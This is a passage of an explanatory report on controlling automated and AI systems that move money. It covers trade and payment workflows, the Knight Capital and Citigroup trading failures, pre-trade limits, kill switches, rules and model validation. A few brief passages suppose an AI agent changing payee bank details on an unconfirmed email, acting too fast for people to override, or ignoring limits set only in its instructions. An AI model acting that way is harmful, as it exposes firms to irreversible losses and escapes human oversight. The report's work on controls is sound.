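# Assurance and control of automated and AI systems that handle large sums of money

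## What do automated systems do with money, and what does it mean to control them?

Automated financial systems are programs, and in a few places physical machines, that place orders on markets, send payments and look after assets. They are run by banks, trading firms, company treasuries and custodians, which hold shares and other assets for their owners. Most of this technology is old. Software has matched buyers with sellers on the large stock exchanges for decades, and a payment between two companies can cross several banks without anybody reading it. Some firms have recently begun to give parts of the work to AI agents, which use a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) to plan and take a sequence of actions with limited human direction.

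The usual safeguards were developed for software that follows steps written in advance. Whether they still work when the software determines its own steps depends a good deal on where in a transaction it acts and whether anyone can recover the money afterwards.

### A share trade and a payment, step by step

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares at about $50 each, a $10 million purchase. A portfolio manager decides to buy the shares and enters the order in an order management system, software that records what the fund wants to trade. The system checks the order against the fund's own rules, such as a limit of 5% of the fund in one company, and either passes it on or sends it back. A human trader then typically picks a broker and a trading algorithm, software that sets the timing, price, quantity or other parameters of orders.

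From here, software acts alone. An order of that size would push the price up if it reached the market all at once, so the algorithm splits it into hundreds of small orders and spreads them over the day. The broker's system runs automatic checks, called pre-trade controls, that can block any of these orders before it reaches the market. The exchange's computer then matches the orders that pass with offers to sell. People chose the total, the algorithm and its settings, but nobody approves each small order.

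An executed trade is only an agreement to exchange. The two sides confirm the details, and a clearing house usually steps between them, becoming the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, so that neither depends on the other staying solvent. Settlement, the exchange itself, normally happens one business day after the trade in the United States. A securities depository, which keeps the central record of who holds what, moves the shares to the buyer's custodian in exchange for the money. The fund's accounting system records the shares in its ledger. The next step is reconciliation, which means comparing two independently kept records of the same transactions or balances and explaining every difference. Software matches the records, and people handle the items it can't match.

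More people are involved in a corporate payment, at least at the start. Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $4 million. When the invoice arrives, software compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what was delivered. If all three match, the invoice goes on a list of payments due. A clerk prepares the payment and someone else approves it, though a sum this large often needs two approvers. Banks call this arrangement maker-checker, and either role can be filled by a person or a system.

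After the last approval, software takes over again. The company's treasury system sends the instruction to its bank, where programs check that the message came from the company, that the account holds enough money, that the payee is not on a sanctions list and that the payment does not resemble fraud. They hold doubtful payments for an analyst to review and send the others to the payment system. The supplier's bank then credits the supplier. When the company receives its bank statement, software matches it against the ledger.

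So people act on the whole sum early in the process and on the exceptions late in it. In between, when the money moves, software mostly runs without them.

Settlement finality, the point after which nobody can revoke a transfer, falls somewhere in that middle. The law and each payment system's rules determine when it occurs. In the systems that central banks run for large payments, a payment typically becomes final once the central bank credits the receiving bank's account. The sender may be able to cancel before then, but afterwards can only ask for the money back or sue for it. Finality is useful because the supplier's bank can lend out the $4 million straight away, knowing that nobody will unwind the payment if the manufacturer goes bankrupt an hour later. But a mistaken payment becomes final just as quickly. The rules for card payments and many direct debits give the payer weeks or longer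 to dispute a charge. A share trade binds both sides from execution, a day before settlement. Exchanges cancel obvious mistakes only under narrow conditions, so a buyer who regrets a trade otherwise has to sell the shares at whatever price the market offers.

### Four kinds of automation

People in finance call some of this automation "robotics", which misleads outsiders because the word usually means software robots. These are programs that carry out fixed clerical steps in other programs, such as processing invoices, and the trade name is robotic process automation. Physical machines also handle money. Cash machines pay out banknotes and often take them in, sorting machines count notes and pull out suspected forgeries, and safes in shops count and store the day's takings.

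A software robot opens an email, copies the invoice number into the accounting system and presses a button, but it fails if the button has moved. A fixed-rule trading algorithm similarly follows set instructions, such as selling 1% of a holding every three minutes unless the price drops below $48. It produces the same orders from the same inputs, so engineers can replay a bad day and look for the faulty line of code.

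Developers train a statistical or machine-learning model on past transactions with known outcomes instead of writing its rules themselves. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until it reliably reproduces those outcomes. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes what it calls classical machine learning in roughly this way and lists its common uses: scoring payments for fraud, deciding on loans, spotting possible money laundering, and forecasting how much cash a firm will need. Such a model usually produces a number, such as a 93% chance of fraud, and another program or a person decides what to do next. The model can also go wrong when its code has no faults, because this year's customers no longer resemble those in the training data.

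An AI agent breaks the goal it is given into sub-tasks, chooses and calls tools (a database, a payment interface, another model), checks the results and revises its plan. An agent processing the $4 million invoice might notice that the supplier's bank details differ from last year's, search the mailbox, find a message announcing a change of bank, and update the record. A careful clerk would also find the message, but would telephone the supplier to confirm the change before updating the record.

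The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, noted in the June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them, and that some errors may appear only once the agent is live. The final text of October, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank can therefore rely less on a three-month-old test of an agent than on an equally old test of a fixed-rule algorithm that nobody has changed.

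In practice, systems mix these types. A trading algorithm may take a machine-learning forecast as an input, and an agent can operate a software robot. For control, who decided the system's steps, and when, matters more than what the vendor calls the product.

### Controls, and evidence that they work

A control is a rule, limit, check or procedure that prevents, detects or corrects an error or an unauthorised act. Preventive controls work before the money moves, such as a broker's order limits, a second approver or a sanctions check. Detective controls, such as reconciliation or a daily report of unusually large trades, find what has already gone wrong. Corrective controls repair the damage, such as a procedure for recalling a payment or an opposite trade that closes an unwanted position. A kill switch, which immediately cancels open orders and stops new ones, fits these categories badly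 because it responds to a problem that has already begun but only prevents further damage.

Preventive controls are often no better than detective ones when transactions are slow and reversible. A good check at the end of the day can cost less than approving every item, and may catch more, because people who approve hundreds of items a day stop reading them. Detection is less useful once settlement is final, because by then the firm can mainly use it to measure its loss.

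Assurance is evidence from someone independent of the operator that the controls exist and work. For example, requiring a second approval for payments is a control, and an auditor who checks sixty randomly chosen payments for that approval is producing assurance. Validation is narrower, and means independent testing of whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use. For a fraud model, this includes testing whether its scores separate fraudulent from honest payments in data that was not used to build it. A model can pass validation while the controls around it fail, for instance if nobody acts on its alerts.

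Banks commonly divide this work into three lines of defence. The first is the business itself, such as the trading desk or the payments department, which takes the risk and runs the everyday controls. The second is the risk function, which sets or challenges limits and watches the firm as a whole. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two. The Financial Stability Board applies nearly the same scheme to AI. Business staff assess the controls and risks of each use of AI, the risk function keeps a firm-wide view and may independently assess areas such as data quality and model performance, and audit gives assurance in proportion to the stakes. The Board calls it essential that the people who test, evaluate and audit AI stay separate from its developers and have enough skill and authority to challenge them. How formal the arrangement is varies with the size of the firm.

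The three lines also work at very different speeds. Controls inside the business can act in milliseconds, while a risk department may look at a daily report and auditors may check once a year. If an error unfolds in minutes, only the business's own controls, mostly the automatic ones, can act in time.

### Speed, size and reversibility

How strict does a control have to be? Three properties of the transaction settle most of it, and a rough formula shows how they combine. If a system makes r wrong transactions a second, runs for t seconds before somebody stops it, and each transaction is worth v, of which the firm can recover a share q, then the loss is about

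L = r × t × v × (1 − q)

The figures in these examples are invented. A clerk using a wrong account number sends one $50,000 payment an hour for eight hours, misdirecting $400,000. If the bank recovers three quarters of it (q = 0.75), the company loses $100,000. In the second example, a trading program sends 100 faulty orders a second, each buying $10,000 of shares, and after one minute the firm owns $60 million of unwanted shares. It can resell them, so q is high, and if selling costs 2%, the firm loses $1.2 million. In the third, a firm sends a single $60 million payment to a fraudster, who empties the account before anyone calls the bank. The rate of transactions hardly matters here, because q is close to zero and one payment is enough to lose almost all of the $60 million.

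The trading firm can best protect itself by limiting the rate of orders (r) and the time they run before someone stops them (t), using rate caps and a kill switch that somebody will use. Neither would have helped the fraud victim, who needed a control that checked the value of the payment (v) before it became final. This is why the Financial Stability Board's recommended practices include human approval for payments above a set value.

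The formula also shows what is new about agents, which can make irrevocable transfers at machine speed if they have access to a payment system. In the past, the fastest systems mostly handled transactions that a firm could offset with further trades, while clerks processed large irrevocable payments more slowly. That delay acted as a control, although nobody designed it as one. The Board's June draft warned that the risks from agents can materialise "at great speed" and that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or remedy what an agent has done.

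### How far AI agents are in use

When the Board published that draft, Reuters reported that 52% of financial-sector respondents to a survey said they were actively adopting agentic AI (carried by TechCentral, 2026). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, along with AI vendors and regulators, between October 2025 and January 2026.

"Active adoption" is a broad category that includes both firms piloting agents (29%) and those at the two later stages, which the Centre calls scaling and transforming (23%). Fintechs, the younger technology-led firms, report more adoption than traditional institutions (57% against 45%), but nearly all of that gap consists of pilots. Among fintechs, 25% are past the pilot stage, compared with 23% of traditional institutions.

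Participation in the survey was also voluntary, and respondents rated their own firms. Invitations went out through partner organisations, direct outreach and LinkedIn, and the Centre cautions that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Of the 352 firms, 129 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000, and 53% of respondents spent under $100,000 a year on AI of all kinds. The 52% figure is therefore a share of firms, most of them fairly small, and does not measure the share of money that agents handle.

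Other figures depend mostly on what the survey asked. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that a 2026 survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the answer, found that 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agentic AI and 21% had agents in production. The 21% is close to Cambridge's 23%, and between a fifth and a quarter of responding firms is probably the better figure to remember. In October 2026, PYMNTS reported from its own research that 95% of large financial firms widely used newer AI tools in data and technology processes. This much larger figure covers AI tools in general and does not measure the use of agents that handle money.

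Firms use AI agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to Reuters. A Financial Stability Board case study describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. The bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. It doesn't send payments, but a bad rule that analysts approved by mistake could block honest customers or let fraud through.

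The Board wrote in June that there was "little evidence at present" of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content, as language models do) trading fully autonomously. It relied on a February review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, a separate body. Firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution. The Board's finding applies only to generative AI; fixed-rule and machine-learning systems trade all day without a person approving each order. Trading firms also seldom publicize what works, so the lack of public evidence is less reassuring than it sounds.

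Financial firms appear to be moving towards greater use of AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board cited firms' growing interest in agents as one reason for strengthening its recommendations on them in the final October text. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can run on their own for hours. Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, said that agents that run for longer were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

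## How does a trading system run out of control, and what stops it?

Real failures have been larger than the invented example above, in which a faulty trading program bought $60 million of unwanted shares in a minute. Regulators have described two of them almost minute by minute, both at firms that had limits and people watching screens. In August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unwanted orders. In May 2022, software at Citigroup's London broker carried out an instruction that a trader had entered at more than 7,000 times the intended size.

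### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems, an order router called SMARS, took a "parent" order from elsewhere in the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order in the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm, traces the failure back to events nine years before the loss.

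SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything started Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders without stopping.

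In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders that was due to open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but one technician missed a server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

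From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Before the open, Knight also received 212 parent orders meant for the opening auction, and the flag on these orders activated Power Peg. It kept sending child orders for each parent order even after it was filled, because the part of Knight's software that recorded this had no link to pass the information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them, and in the other 74 it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

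The loss was roughly 7% of those positions, so q, the share Knight recovered in the earlier formula, was about 0.93. But q depended on the speed and length of the run. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the market's volume while the price moved by over 10%. The program was pushing prices up where it bought and down where it sold, so a smaller run would probably have cost less per share.

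The problem lasted 45 minutes even though senior staff noticed at the open that a large position was building in an account for trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the large position came from.

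Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response to a bad release. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers then ran Power Peg.

The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It probably could have, but it would only have caught this particular cause. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after real trading resumed. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC faulted it for reacting so narrowly, without broadly considering whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a program may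 fail, so a limit that works regardless of the cause is more useful than a repair of the last fault.

### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

Two British regulators fined Citigroup's London broker and published their findings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether large banks and investment firms are sound. Most of the following account comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details about the monitoring and testing.

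A client had asked to sell index futures, contracts whose value follows a worldwide set of shares. A trader wanted to offset part of the bank's resulting risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion.

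The screen also had a field that normally showed the basket's value at a reference price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the program used a default price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Most reported soft blocks, limits that a trader can override, and some reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot. The trader chose to override the soft blocks rather than cancel everything. A warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because market data was missing. The trader then clicked OK in a last box to confirm 291 orders worth about $196 billion.

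| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. That percentage overstates how well they worked, because the orders still free to trade were worth more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. The choice of algorithm probably mattered as much as the controls. It spread the sales over the day, so in just under 14 minutes it had sold only $1.4 billion. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes after the selling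 began, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

None of the people monitoring for such errors found it. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave. Eight minutes before the pop-up, it had handed over to a team that usually monitored clients' orders. In six seconds, 284 alerts about very large orders appeared on that team's screen, but the team did not escalate them. While prices fell, the team phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team sent an email at 09:31, 20 minutes after the orders were cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

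The trader found the error more or less by luck, while checking at 09:07 whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade properly. The screen should have shown the bank long about $1.1 billion in shares, but it showed the bank $800 million short, with the position falling fast. Cancelling took several attempts and was finished at 09:10:30.

The main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. In London the highest limit was $2 billion and applied to each order separately, so a basket of 349 orders just under the limit could have been worth nearly $700 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup tested its systems only one at a time. Testing how an order flowed through all of them might have exposed the gap.

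Within two weeks the firm had added a basket limit of $4 billion and cut the limit per order to $250 million. These limits would stop another $444 billion basket. But $4 billion is 69 times the order the trader intended, and well above the $1.4 billion of sales that caused the loss. If a trader entered a basket at fifty times its proper size, the firm would again depend on soft warnings and on someone watching the trades.

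### What each pre-trade control catches

RTS 6, the European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading firms, requires five kinds of pre-trade control. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) how it expects firms to apply them.

A price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from the market price, such as an offer to sell a $50 share for $5. Knight had a version of this control, which limited prices to within 9.5% of the best quoted price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 parent orders had. It might not have helped much anyway, because a collar does not reject ordinarily priced orders, however many there are.

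Citigroup had a related control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%.

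Limits on the value and volume of an order catch extra zeros and numbers typed into the wrong field. A firm needs both. The value limit is set in money and requires a price, so it may not work when the price feed is down. The volume limit is set in shares and still works then, but it doesn't account for price, and 200 million shares is a much larger order at $500 a share than at ten cents.

ESMA also expects firms to check the parent order as well as its child orders, because every slice of an absurd order can look reasonable. Firms are expected to keep a running total of the child orders so that they never exceed the parent. Power Peg lost this running-total check in 2005. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

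A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a system may send in a given time. It can catch a program stuck in a loop without checking whether the orders are right. Message limits seem to have triggered most of the order suspensions in Citigroup's trading system, where 234 of the alerts about suspended orders concerned the message rate. But a firm has to set the limit high enough for its busiest day of legitimate trading, and a faulty program running just below that limit can send a great many orders.

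A repeated-execution throttle counts how often a trading strategy has run and switches it off after a set number of runs, until a person turns it back on. This control best fits Knight's failure, in which one strategy repeatedly acted on the same 212 orders. ESMA accepts that some firms may not need throttles, for instance if their strategies do not repeat, but those firms must justify this in their yearly self-assessment.

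A credit limit caps the total a broker lets a customer owe, and a position limit caps the total a desk or the whole firm may hold. US rules require such thresholds for each customer and for the broker itself. These limits are the last resort among automatic checks because they catch any fault that pushes a total past its threshold, including faults nobody has thought of.

Suppose a firm caps each order at $1 million, and a faulty program sends 40 orders a second of exactly that size. Every order passes, and in one minute the program sends 40 × 60 × $1 million = $2.4 billion in orders. If the firm also caps its total exposure at $50 million, the fiftieth order reaches that cap, and the run ends after 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 seconds.

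This only works if the firm counts correctly. Suppose it counts completed trades but not orders still waiting in the market, and the exchange's reports take two seconds to arrive. Another 80 orders go out in the meantime, and the exposure reaches $130 million before trading stops. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups left out outstanding orders in this way. A firm can also undercount by subtracting sales from purchases. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totaled $6.65 billion, but the purchases exceeded the sales by only $350 million, so a limit on the difference would have reacted very late.

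Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the firm would have reached its $2 million limit almost at once if the limit had been connected to the router. A limit that tight might also have stopped the firm's trading on ordinary mornings, since the account collected unmatched trades from several systems. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the runaway trading in less than a minute, at a cost of perhaps $7 million.

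### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory for firms under RTS 6 and strongly recommends soft blocks. It does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders also may not get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones that each fall within the limit. A firm can still send an order that has hit a limit, but it needs a written procedure for this, and changing the limit should involve risk and compliance staff.

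Traders adjust their own limits when they can. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum-value setting in one quoting system 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's policy required.

Firms use soft blocks because an unusual order is often correct. A pension fund may want to sell ten times its normal amount, and a hard limit low enough to catch every mistake would stop a lot of genuine business. So the firm also sets a lower threshold, at which the trader gets a warning and decides whether to proceed. But people learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong, and Citigroup's pop-up let a trader dismiss several hundred with one click, without having to read them.

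ESMA recommends that traders should have to make some active input to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. This is better than a click, but how much better depends on what the trader has to enter. The Citigroup trader believed 58 million was the right number and might well have typed it again into the same field. Typing the total value in dollars would have been a real test, because the trader would have had to compare $58 million with $444 billion. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading, so that the decision is not left to the person who made the mistake.

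### What a kill switch does, and who should press it

A kill switch stops orders but does not reverse trades already made. If Knight had pressed one after five minutes, it would still have accidentally owned several hundred million dollars of shares and owed several hundred million dollars of others. It would have had to sell the shares it owned and buy the ones it owed at whatever price the market offered. At the average rate of loss during the incident, it would have lost about $50 million. After Citigroup's trader cancelled the basket, the firm still had to deal with the $1.4 billion of shares it had already sold.

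Knight's mistake with the seven servers shows why a team should stop a faulty system before repairing it. A team that diagnoses a fault while the system is still connected to the market loses money in the meantime and may make the fault worse. Knight had built software that automatically shut down trading when losses passed a limit, but only for certain strategies of one trading group. SMARS had no procedure for halting when it behaved abnormally.

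RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader to monitor trading in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for this role, and it considers that an IT department lacks the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. At Knight, however, technology staff were dealing with the problem, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The two positions are compatible if a firm lets its technicians stop a system and has the risk function decide when trading resumes. ESMA also expects a firm to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent.

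People hesitate to stop a system because halting a healthy one is costly and embarrassing. A simple calculation suggests when they should stop it anyway. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs $1 million (an invented figure), a real fault costs $10 million a minute, as at Knight, and the staff want one more minute to investigate. If p is the chance that the fault is real, waiting costs p × $10 million on average, and stopping now costs (1 − p) × $1 million. The two are equal when p is 1/11, so the staff should stop the system as soon as they think the chance of a real fault is above about 9%. In practice nobody knows the loss per minute during a fault, which is a good reason to choose the threshold in advance and write it down.

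Pressing the kill switch can also do harm. Many firms hold positions that offset each other, such as shares bought against futures sold, and if the switch cancels the orders on one side, the firm is left exposed on the other. A small incident at Citigroup in May 2018 had this effect, although an exchange's size limit caused it, not a kill switch. A client wanted to move a holding of 3.5 million shares to Citigroup, which meant buying and selling the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split up the purchase and sent 2 million shares of it, but they did not notice that the sale had been rejected until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

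Market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, are another difficult case. When one withdraws, others find it harder to trade, and the firm may have promised the exchange that it would keep quoting. A broker that shuts off its router also blocks customers whose orders were fine. A switch that can only shut everything down is therefore a poor design. ESMA describes responses that can be limited to one algorithm in a single instrument, market or client account, and can extend to cancelling orders or leaving the market entirely. A firm can then stop the part that looks wrong early, on weak evidence, and keep the complete shutdown for cases where it cannot tell which part is at fault. Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone, but they do so to protect the market, not to rescue one firm.

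### What the law requires

The main rule in the United States is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The broker must have financial controls that prevent orders above its preset credit and capital thresholds, as well as erroneous orders, such as those that exceed sensible limits on price or size or look like duplicates. Other controls must ensure that the broker complies with regulations. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

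The rule sets no figures but requires controls to be "reasonably designed", which leaves much to the firm's judgment. Knight had judged that it complied. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC held that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Citigroup's two fines, £27.8 million from the FCA and £33.9 million from the Prudential Regulation Authority, together exceeded its trading loss. The latter fine was the first under that authority's algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised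 the authority.

RTS 6, which is binding law in the EU, is more specific. Besides the five pre-trade controls and real-time monitoring, it requires firms to test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months, and to assess and validate their algorithms every year. ESMA's briefing of February 2026 is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. But ESMA encourages national regulators to use the briefing in inspections, and the law firm CMS advises clients in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

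The briefing came from a joint exercise by European regulators in 2024, which followed a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. ESMA does not name the firm behind the crash, but it was almost certainly Citigroup, whose mistaken orders traded in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, among other countries. The regulators found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that firms set and governed these controls in different ways that were "not always robust".

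Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI, so ESMA applies the existing rules. If a program determines the timing, price or quantity of an order, this is algorithmic trading, even if a trader approves the order before it is sent. A program that only identifies an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. An AI agent could meet the definition or not, depending on whether it fills in the order's details or only suggests a trade.

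ESMA recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining machine-learning components. Some firms now feed signals from neural networks and generative AI straight into conventional trading algorithms, often with no human in between, and firms should take this into account when they set pre-trade limits. Because compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms work, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. CMS notes that many AI tools may not be. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

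Most of these controls work without anyone having to explain the system's decisions. A value or exposure limit applies to the order itself, whether a fixed rule, a neural network or an AI agent produced it. Where the limit is placed matters more than what produced the order. ESMA suggests coding hard blocks into the algorithm where possible, but Power Peg's counter was inside the algorithm and stopped working when Knight moved it. The SEC wanted checks immediately before orders reached the market. This is clearly the better place for an AI agent's limits, since a language model can't be relied on to follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. The throttle is harder to apply to an agent because it counts repetitions of a strategy, and an agent that plans each step anew may never repeat one exactly. The firm would have to count orders or money instead.

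## How is a model tested before it is trusted with money?

Limits on orders contain sudden accidents, but they do much less about a model that loses money slowly through ordinary-looking orders, or one that understates the risk of a bank's positions by half. Validation is supposed to find such faults before the model handles money. Many of the tests simply compare what a model predicted with what then happened. Interpreting the results is harder, because a year of data often can't distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, and anyone who tries enough worthless models will find one that looks excellent.

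### The parts of a validation

The main American reference is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other bank regulators in April 2026. It divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

The validator checks the model's conceptual soundness, or the soundness of its design, by reading the developers' documentation and questioning their choice of method, inputs and assumptions. For example, one input to a fraud model might record whether the customer telephoned the bank about the payment. Customers usually call after a fraud, so the input predicts fraud very well in old records but is useless at the moment of payment, when nobody has called yet. A validator who thinks about how the bank will use the model can find this fault without running any test. For models whose workings are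 hard to follow, SR 26-2 allows other evidence of soundness, such as a comparison with a second model.

The same review also checks the data. Customers can take weeks to notice a fraud, so last month's records contain frauds that the bank still counts as legitimate payments. In trading data, a price history that includes only companies that still exist makes buying shares after a steep fall look safer than it was, because it leaves out the companies that went bankrupt.

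Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened, preferably in a later period than the training data covers. If the model gives 400 payments a 90% chance of fraud, about 360 should be fraudulent. If only 280 are, its scores are too high. But the bank blocks most payments with such scores and may never learn which were legitimate. To check the scores, it can investigate a random sample of the blocked payments, or let a few small suspicious payments through and treat the losses as the cost of the test.

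Monitoring repeats the comparison while the model is in use, because fraudsters change their methods and the bank gains new customers and products. The bank should decide in advance how large a deviation will lead it to adjust or replace the model, so that staff can't explain away each bad month separately.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, such as when there is an urgent business need, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated. The guidance also keeps the older idea of effective challenge, which means that the people who criticise a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed.

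### From a replay to the live market

A trading algorithm also has to work correctly as software when it interacts with other firms' software. Developers usually start with simulation, feeding the program recorded market data to see which orders it would have sent. This can reveal a miscalculated order size or an endless loop, but not how the market would have responded, because recorded prices don't react to the program's orders. Knight's mistaken orders, for example, moved the prices of the stocks it was trading, and recordings of earlier days would not have contained those movements.

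The firm next runs a conformance test, connecting to a test version of the exchange's system to check that each side handles the other's messages correctly. The test covers rejected orders, partly filled orders, cancellations and a lost connection. The EU's RTS 6 requires such tests when a firm first connects to a venue and again after material changes. The tests show only that the systems communicate properly. Knight's unwanted orders would probably have passed, since exchanges accepted millions of them.

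Stress tests put the system under unusual strain. RTS 6 prescribes doubled volume, and a useful test also removes things the system relies on. If Citigroup's testers had switched off the price feed and entered a large basket, they might have seen the screen fall back on a price of −1 before the trader did in May 2022.

The last step is to release the algorithm with a small amount of money. RTS 6 requires firms to limit the number of instruments and venues a new algorithm trades on, the value and number of its orders, and the positions it may build up. A fault that would cost $10 million a minute at full size costs roughly $100,000 a minute at 1% of that size. Knight installed its code in stages, but this gave no such protection because the code then went live everywhere on the same morning without a cap on the amount traded. However, a small release teaches the firm little about how the algorithm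 will behave at full size, because trading 1% of the eventual volume barely moves prices.

### Was the risk model right? The Basel test

Banks also use models to measure risk, and the most common measure is value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Banks use VaR to set limits for trading desks, and regulators have long used it to set the capital a bank must hold against trading losses.

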